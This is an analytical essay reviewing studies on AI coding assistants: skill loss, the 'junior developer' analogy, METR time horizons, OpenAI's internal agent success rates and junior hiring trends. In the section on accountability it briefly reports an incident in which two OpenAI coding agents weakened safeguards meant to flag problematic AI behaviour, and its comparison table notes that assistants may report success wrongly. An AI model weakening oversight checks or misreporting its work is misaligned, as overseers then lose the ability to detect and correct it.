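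Learning can also last when people use AI for real work. Yao describes a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of customer-support workers whose AI assistant sometimes went offline. During these outages, workers who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. This suggests they had learned from it, an effect that a one-hour experiment would be poorly suited to detect. However, support workers see many similar problems and can reuse good answers. A developer who delegates a whole feature to an agent may never read the code they could have learned from.

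On balance, the experiments make it likely that people who have AI write unfamiliar code for them remember less about it, at least when they are in a hurry. The evidence that they become worse programmers is much weaker. Most of the programming experiments had fewer than 60 participants and used short, self-contained tasks. Many tested only students, who may be less practised than professionals at reading code they didn't write. Fan cites a review of 56 studies, only 21% of which had enough participants to meet minimum standards, and concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is helping or harming skills across the population.

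### Which skills matter if agents do the debugging

Most of these tests banned AI, but a developer in 2026 can usually ask an agent to find a bug. A student in Balepur and colleagues' study asked why anyone should learn all this if the AI can build the program.

Some of what the tests measured probably matters less now. Few developers need to remember the names of their functions, and Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering syntax will become less important than designing a system. Skill at debugging may also matter less in many cases. If a test fails, an agent can change the code and rerun the test until it passes, and the developer may never need to know what was wrong.

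An agent can't always tell from the code what the program is supposed to do. Suppose a shop offers 10% off and charges £5 for delivery. On a £100 order, the total is £95 if the discount applies only to the goods and £94.50 if it also covers delivery. Both versions run without errors, and an agent can switch between them in a minute. Someone still has to know which one the shop wants and notice if the total is wrong, which takes knowledge of the business more than knowledge of the code.

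Other faults don't show up in ordinary use. A page in the iximiuz dashboard ran normally without a check on profile links, and the developer found the security hole because they knew the check should be there. An agent told to look for security holes might have found it too, but the developer would still have to think to ask, then judge whether the answer was credible. They could do this without remembering every line of code, but probably not without understanding the ideas that Shen and Tamkin's conceptual questions were meant to test.

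This judgement matters most when the AI is wrong. Yao cites an experiment in which consultants were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution when they used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities. GPT-4 is old, and current models would fail on different tasks, but people may still follow a wrong answer that sounds confident.

Existing skills may also fade if people stop using them. According to Yao, after some hospitals introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors working without it found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. This was a comparison over time and not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed. None of the programming experiments above tested whether experienced developers lose skills in this way.

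A more useful experiment for current work would let developers use the agent during the test. Researchers could have some developers learn a system by writing it and others by delegating the writing to an agent, then give everyone the same agent and ask them to review a proposed change with a hidden fault. If the second group approved the faulty change more often, their weaker understanding would matter even when agents do the debugging. If both groups caught the fault equally often, the lower quiz scores would matter mainly for work where AI is unavailable or not allowed.

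## Is an assistant like a junior developer?

Developers who have an agent write their code probably learn less from the work. They still have to decide which tasks to give the agent and how closely to check its work. A popular rule of thumb for both decisions is to treat the agent like a junior developer.

### What the comparison gets right

In *Treat Your AI Assistant Like an Overconfident Junior Developer*, Crnjanski reports that Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, likens AI assistants to junior developers. She describes the assistants as fast, capable and eager, but overconfident. When a process fails, for example, an assistant may correctly adjust a memory limit but miss a deeper conflict between the packages the program relies on. It may also write tests so rigid that they need as much debugging as the code itself. Anyone who has reviewed juniors' work will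 recognise these mistakes and Böckeler's remedies: explaining the context, splitting large tasks into small steps, saving often enough to undo a bad change, and not accepting code just because its tests pass.

Skycak, in *An LLM is like a Well-Read, Skilled Junior*, adds that an assistant is useful for brainstorming and for building something fully specified, but that most senior work falls between the two. A skilled junior given a senior-level project may build something that runs but doesn't solve the problem, and not notice, which is a good reason to review more than the code. Skycak also writes that AI tools "choke" on anything outside standard logic, but this claim is based on one person's undated experience and fits poorly with the newer evidence below.

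AI companies use similar language. In September 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of the tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days, which is more than most people would give an intern, but people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

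The comparison also fits the iximiuz dashboard, where the agent did well only once it had small tasks and explicit instructions.

### Objections from practitioners

In *Your AI Coding Assistant Is Not a “Junior Developer”* (2026), Kretz and Steinhagen, who write software for particle accelerators and detectors, accept that juniors and assistants both produce uneven work that benefits from review. They object to the trust that comes with the comparison. People are patient with a junior because they expect the junior to learn from corrections and need less checking each month. An assistant does not learn from corrections in this way. By this argument, having spent months correcting an assistant gives a reviewer no reason to check its fiftieth pull request less carefully than its first.

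That seems right, but trust can also come from a good record. People rely on calculators, which don't learn. If an assistant has done one kind of task correctly several hundred times, a reviewer can reasonably check such tasks less, at least until the model changes. In Lijo's calculation, someone had to check 352 drafts before relying on a very low error rate, so the record may need to be about that long.

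Kretz and Steinhagen also cite Lee and See's 2004 analysis of people who operate automated systems. Operators who trust a partly reliable system too much stop monitoring it, and the rare failures then do much more damage. However, Kretz and Steinhagen give no data showing that developers who think of an assistant as a junior check its work less. The label might make them check more, which is what Böckeler intends. Researchers could test this by randomly varying how they describe the same assistant to reviewers.

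In *The Robot is not a Junior Developer*, Dupont thinks that comparing an assistant to a junior developer underrates its ability. To Dupont, Anthropic's Claude feels like a talented senior developer who is always on their first day in the team. Experienced newcomers can read a project quickly, but they tend to assume that the team follows the usual standards and that every pattern is deliberate. Both are often wrong, because an earlier developer may not have known the standard, or the team may have abandoned the pattern last week. The real rules are in old commits, chat messages and people's memories. A person absorbs them over time, while an assistant starts each session without them unless someone has written them down.

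Dupont's description predicts different failures from the junior comparison. A junior would likely struggle with difficult work even with all the necessary information, while a senior on their first day would likely manage that work but get a simple change wrong if it depended on something unwritten. The line of code in METR's first trial that had to stay for compatibility is an example of the second kind of failure.

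To address this, Dupont suggests adding explanatory files throughout the project and giving agents detailed instructions, but warns that a long prompt full of irrelevant detail can confuse the model. Someone therefore has to predict which assumptions the assistant will get wrong on each change, and only a person who knows the project can do that well. Dupont's comparison also has a limit, because a good senior developer on their first day asks questions when stuck, and the iximiuz agent did not.

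Beck, in *The Bet On Juniors Just Got Better*, thinks people misunderstand why companies should hire juniors. At first, a junior's work is worth less than their pay and the senior attention they need. The company accepts this loss in the hope that the junior will become productive and later train others. Comparing a junior's current output with an assistant's leaves out that future value, so Beck advises managing juniors for learning instead of production.

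Beck expects AI to improve this bet by shortening the period of loss. If 20% of juniors leave each year, the share who leave within t years is 1 − 0.8^t. With a loss-making period of 24 months, 36% leave before the company breaks even, and with nine months, 15% do. The arithmetic is correct, but the nine months are an assumption. If AI shortened the period only to 18 months, 28% would still leave before the company broke even. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the post.

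The experiments on learning also give reason for caution, since people who had AI write unfamiliar code usually remembered less about it. Beck instead wants juniors to spend the time they save asking how else they could have solved the problem and what more they should test, but admits that this won't happen by itself. Kretz and Steinhagen would rather have juniors develop judgement first. They suggest assignments where juniors work without the assistant for the first sprint (a planning period that usually lasts a couple of weeks), so they form their own picture of the problem. Nobody has yet compared these two approaches with professional developers.

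### Six parts of the comparison

An assistant can resemble a junior in some respects and not in others. The table gives typical cases, and both columns have exceptions.

| Property | Junior developer | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of knowledge | A few languages and tools | Some knowledge of almost every common language and tool |
| Knowledge of the project | Little at first, then grows through work and conversation | Whatever it can read in the project or someone has written down for it |
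| Reliability | Worse on harder tasks, and often asks when stuck | Varies greatly by type of task, and may report success wrongly |
| Learning | From its own mistakes and from colleagues | From updated notes and from new models |
| Accountability | Answers to colleagues and an employer | None, so the person using it must answer for the code |
| Cost | Salary and senior time | Usage fees and senior time |

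The comparison fits worst on breadth. An assistant can move between dozens of languages in an afternoon, which no junior can do, and that ability is useful to people who are experts in something else. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down more on tasks they knew well.

**Learning** is more complicated than Kretz and Steinhagen's objection suggests, because a team can record corrections in an instruction file that the assistant may not otherwise remember. *A Few Pages of Markdown* linked such files to a smaller loss of code quality. Suppose a correction takes five minutes to explain and matters in 40 sessions. Repeating it each time would take over three hours and writing it down once might take ten minutes, whereas a junior would need only the first five-minute explanation.

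New models can bring much larger improvements without any mentoring from the user. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a newer model from the same company. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

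This pilot used a single task with an easily measured result. No group worked without AI, so the pilot can't show how much either model helps overall. Still, it suggests that a reviewer's understanding of what an assistant can do may go out of date quickly. The reviewer could also overestimate a new model, because it may make mistakes they haven't learned to look for.

**Accountability** differs between a junior developer and an assistant even when their work is equally good. If a junior conceals a failed test, a manager can ask why, and the junior has a reputation to protect. Kretz and Steinhagen point out that developers can infer a model's objectives only from its behaviour in the situations they have tested. The concern has some basis in practice. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions an incident report in which OpenAI said two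 of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Kretz and Steinhagen suggest that reviewers ask whether the person submitting a change can explain it without consulting the AI. For software that controls medical devices or infrastructure, they want a clearly marked point at which a human must sign off.

The **cost** of an assistant varies widely, and it isn't necessarily cheap labour, even before counting the time senior developers spend reviewing its work. In April 2026, Claude Code cost far less than a developer's salary at the company that set out to double its output. By October, the median researcher at OpenAI was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, according to EconoTimes, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using $23,000 worth. At the median rate, 250 working days would cost $600,000, several times what most junior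 developers earn. However, list prices overstate what OpenAI pays to run its own models, and few other employers would allow such heavy use.

### Long tasks with clear answers

The usual advice to give assistants only small, routine jobs partly reflects older models. METR tracks the progress of models with a measure called the time horizon. Researchers measure or estimate how long a skilled person would need for each of a set of tasks, and they give those tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

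In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. On most of METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them. These people were not juniors, so comparing an assistant to a junior developer underrates it on this kind of work.

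The exact number of hours is less certain than the direction. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that estimates have become noisier because there are few very long tasks, and researchers have often had to guess how long a person would take on them. In early 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that far too low. The later figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast, but METR had switched to harder tasks, so it doesn't settle which view was right.

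METR's earlier set included 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. She also describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, a program that translates code in the C language into machine instructions. Although the results were imperfect, these were not routine projects, and each would take a person weeks or months.

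A compiler is a good project for an agent because its job is unusually well defined. The rules of C already exist, and the agent can run thousands of test programs to check whether its compiler follows them. A task's clarity is separate from its difficulty. People often confuse the two because the clear tasks that senior developers give juniors are usually easy as well.

Few managers would keep a junior developer who failed half their assignments completely, but an agent that does so can still be worth using if its work is quick to check. Suppose a task takes 27 hours by hand, or one hour to specify for an agent and four to review, and half of the agent's attempts fail so badly that the developer has to redo the task by hand. By the formula used earlier, the average is 1 + 4 + 0.5 × 27 = 18.5 hours, a saving of about a third. If the review takes 14 hours because no automatic test can show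 whether the result is right, the average rises to 28.5 hours, which is longer than doing the task by hand.

### Success in ordinary work

Unlike METR's tasks, much ordinary work doesn't have checkable answers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives estimated success rates for tasks that OpenAI researchers handed to agents. EconoTimes reports these rates for work completed without human intervention.

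| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The improvement in seven months is large, but OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If they learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at, the agents would succeed more often even if the model were no better. If they started assigning harder tasks, the figures would understate the improvement.

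The kind of work seems to matter even more than its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at an estimated 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. Monitoring tasks may also be shorter, which would explain part of the difference. Either way, a manager who knew only that an agent succeeds about half the time would trust it too little to monitor training runs and too much to write the code that serves models.

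These rates are far below what METR's time horizons might suggest. Agents at OpenAI succeeded about half the time on tasks of two to four hours, whereas METR's figure for the same success rate is up to 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a much wider gap at a success rate of 80%. Naam used a general index of model ability to project METR's measure forward to September 2026, which gave 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the estimate from OpenAI's internal work, which implies that OpenAI's estimate was about 12 minutes. Even when Naam matched the models, the benchmark-based figure was 33 times OpenAI's.

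Naam concludes that AI is much less capable in real work than the famous charts imply. The internal data do show that a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can be left alone for three working days. But the two measures count different things. METR's tasks have a known solution, while a researcher may give an agent a task that is impossible or badly explained. OpenAI's headline rates also exclude a task if someone had to step in, even if the result was good. According to The Rundown AI's description of OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. A junior developer who finished a day's work after asking one or two questions would be considered successful.

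Another possible reason for the gap is the unwritten knowledge that Dupont emphasises. METR has to give a model everything it needs in the task description, or the task would be unfair. But a colleague who asks for a change to the serving code may forget to mention an older system that depends on it. The published success rates don't distinguish failures caused by missing background from those caused by ordinary difficulty. Researchers could check by adding the missing background to the failed tasks and having an agent retry them.

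### Where "routine work only" still fits

The advice still fits best where the hard part is deciding what to do. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

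Models are improving here too. METR rated recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR, given the staff's verdict. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, partly because people have to judge every answer.

Much senior software work resembles designing a test. It requires choosing a goal, predicting how a plausible answer could be wrong and knowing what colleagues need. AI models may improve more slowly at this work because AI developers train them partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easier when a computer can check the answers. It is harder when the answer is a system design that may not prove wrong until two years later.

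Researchers at OpenAI also seem to keep the large decisions for themselves. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agent use increased across the stages of research between January and August 2026, but people still rarely used agents for high-level planning. Agents may plan badly, or researchers may just prefer to do the planning. But agents had also taken over some troubleshooting from internal support teams. People usually take a problem to such a team because they can't solve it themselves, so here the agents supplied knowledge as well as labour.

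It would therefore be better to choose an agent's tasks by how well someone can describe the work and check the result than to limit it to routine work. An agent can take on a difficult change if good tests exist and the project's rules are written down, but a five-line change to a payment system may need an experienced developer if the correct behaviour depends on an agreement that only two people remember.

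This rule depends on the judgement of the person applying it. Developers who can't recognise a faulty answer may think a task is easy to check when it isn't. They may also take an agent's own tests as proof that its code is correct, even though the agent could have based both on the same misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

### Which developers gain most

Beginners should gain most if assistants mainly supply knowledge that beginners lack, but experienced developers should gain most if assistants mainly supply labour that someone must direct and check. Studies of software developers have found each of these patterns, and one study found neither.

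Cui and colleagues found that less experienced developers gained more from autocomplete and were also more likely to use it. Both differences make the average gain larger for juniors than for seniors. If 60% of juniors use a tool and their output rises by 30%, while 40% of seniors use it and theirs rises by 10%, then offering it to everyone raises average output by 18% among juniors and 4% among seniors.

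Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Who Is Using AI to Code?* They trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to more than 30 million GitHub commits by about 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI was writing 29% of Python functions in the United States by the end of 2024, and that this raised developers' quarterly output by 3.6%. Less experienced developers used AI for more of their code, but only experienced developers had a significant gain in output. Experienced users also branched out more readily into new areas of programming.

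The company with the doubling target falls between the two. He and colleagues estimated the average gain after adoption separately for each grade.

| Grade | Developers | Gain in pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Individual contributor | 163 | 27% |
| Senior | 110 | 42% |
| Staff | 55 | 39% |
| Principal | 16 | 38% |
| Management | 42 | 86% |

The differences between the four engineering grades are not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the gains are equal, especially with only 16 principal engineers. The managers' result probably reflects a low starting point, since going from two pull requests a month to four is a gain of 100%. He and colleagues suggest that AI let managers who had previously written little code contribute more.

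The shift from autocomplete to agents may explain why the clear advantage for juniors disappeared at a company that used Cursor and Claude Code. Autocomplete supplies syntax and standard code, which beginners are less likely to know, while an agent needs someone to set the task and review long changes. The shift can't explain why Cui and Daniotti disagree, because Daniotti and colleagues' data end before agents were common.

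The setting is a better explanation for that disagreement. At Microsoft or Accenture, someone else usually decides what a junior developer builds, and colleagues review the result. A beginner on GitHub often chooses the project alone. If AI writes the code but not the plan, the beginner in the company can use it immediately, while the one working alone may produce more code for the same unfinished project. This is only a hypothesis, since neither study randomly varied how much direction people received.

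The studies also differ in how they measured experience and output, and in how developers came to use AI. Daniotti and colleagues could judge experience only from activity on GitHub, so someone who had spent 20 years on private company code might look like a beginner. They counted contributions to public projects, while the other two studies counted pull requests at work. In the study by Cui and colleagues, companies chose at random who got early access, whereas developers in the other two studies chose when to use AI.

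None of these measures subtracts the time others spend on review, either. If a junior's extra pull request takes a senior an hour to correct, the study still counts the junior's whole gain and may record the lost hour as a smaller gain from AI for the senior. Xu and colleagues suspected something like this in Microsoft's open-source projects.

For these reasons, differences in gains between junior and senior developers are weak evidence on whether an assistant supplies labour or expertise. A stronger test would give developers with different levels of experience the same tasks, randomly vary whether a senior developer had specified the work beforehand, and count everyone's time. If specification removed most of the senior developers' advantage, that would suggest the assistant supplies much of the skill needed to write the code, but developers would still need to know what to write.

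### Junior hiring

Employers' behaviour is another way to test the comparison. If an assistant does what junior developers do for less money, companies should hire fewer juniors while keeping their senior developers.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) examined payroll records from ADP, a large American payroll company. The number of software developers aged 22 to 25 peaked in late 2022 and was nearly 20% lower by July 2025, while the number of older developers did not fall. Across all the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of the youngest workers fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

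*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, 2025) used résumés and job advertisements covering about 285,000 American firms. It counted a firm as having adopted AI if the firm had advertised for people to build generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms, while senior employment did not. The fall came mainly from hiring fewer juniors, and the firms did not dismiss more of them. One would expect this if managers found that existing staff could do the work new juniors would have done.

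AI is not the only possible cause. The US central bank began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, which made it more expensive to invest in projects that would pay off only years later. Many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. A change in American tax rules also made software development more expensive from 2022, because companies could no longer deduct its full cost in the same year. Juniors are likely to suffer most in such a downturn, since a company can stop recruiting more easily than it can dismiss people who know its systems. By Beck's reasoning, higher interest rates should hurt juniors in particular, because a junior is an investment that loses money at first.

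Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to rule out such causes by comparing jobs within the same firm. If a company cut back because borrowing had become expensive, it should have hired fewer young people in both exposed and less exposed jobs. They still found the pattern when they left out technology firms and, separately, computing jobs. These checks make interest rates an unlikely explanation for the whole result across occupations. The checks are less convincing for software developers alone, because higher rates and the tax change could have affected a firm's software projects more than its other work.

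The timing also makes it unlikely that AI caused all of the fall. Junior employment began to decline around the end of 2022, when developers had only autocomplete and a new chatbot. Companies may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve, but they could hardly have replaced many juniors with those tools so soon. The continued fall into 2025 is easier to attribute to AI, because the central bank had started cutting interest rates in September 2024. But rates were still far above their 2021 level, so they could still have contributed.

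Both studies use data that end in 2025, when agents had only begun to spread, so they can't show how the much more capable agents of late 2026 affect hiring. Researchers could learn more from companies that gave some teams agents earlier than others for reasons unrelated to the work, such as the order in which departments renewed their software contracts. If AI causes the fall, the teams that got agents first should have stopped recruiting juniors first, even though every team faced the same interest rates and taxes.

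Even if AI did cause most of the fall, this would show only that companies consider it a substitute for what juniors produce now, not that an assistant can replace what Beck thinks juniors are for. A company that stops hiring juniors saves their salaries immediately, while the shortage of experienced developers appears years later. Much of that shortage will affect other employers, because many of the juniors it would have trained would have changed jobs. A company can therefore save money by not training juniors even if the industry ends up with too few people who can check an agent's work.
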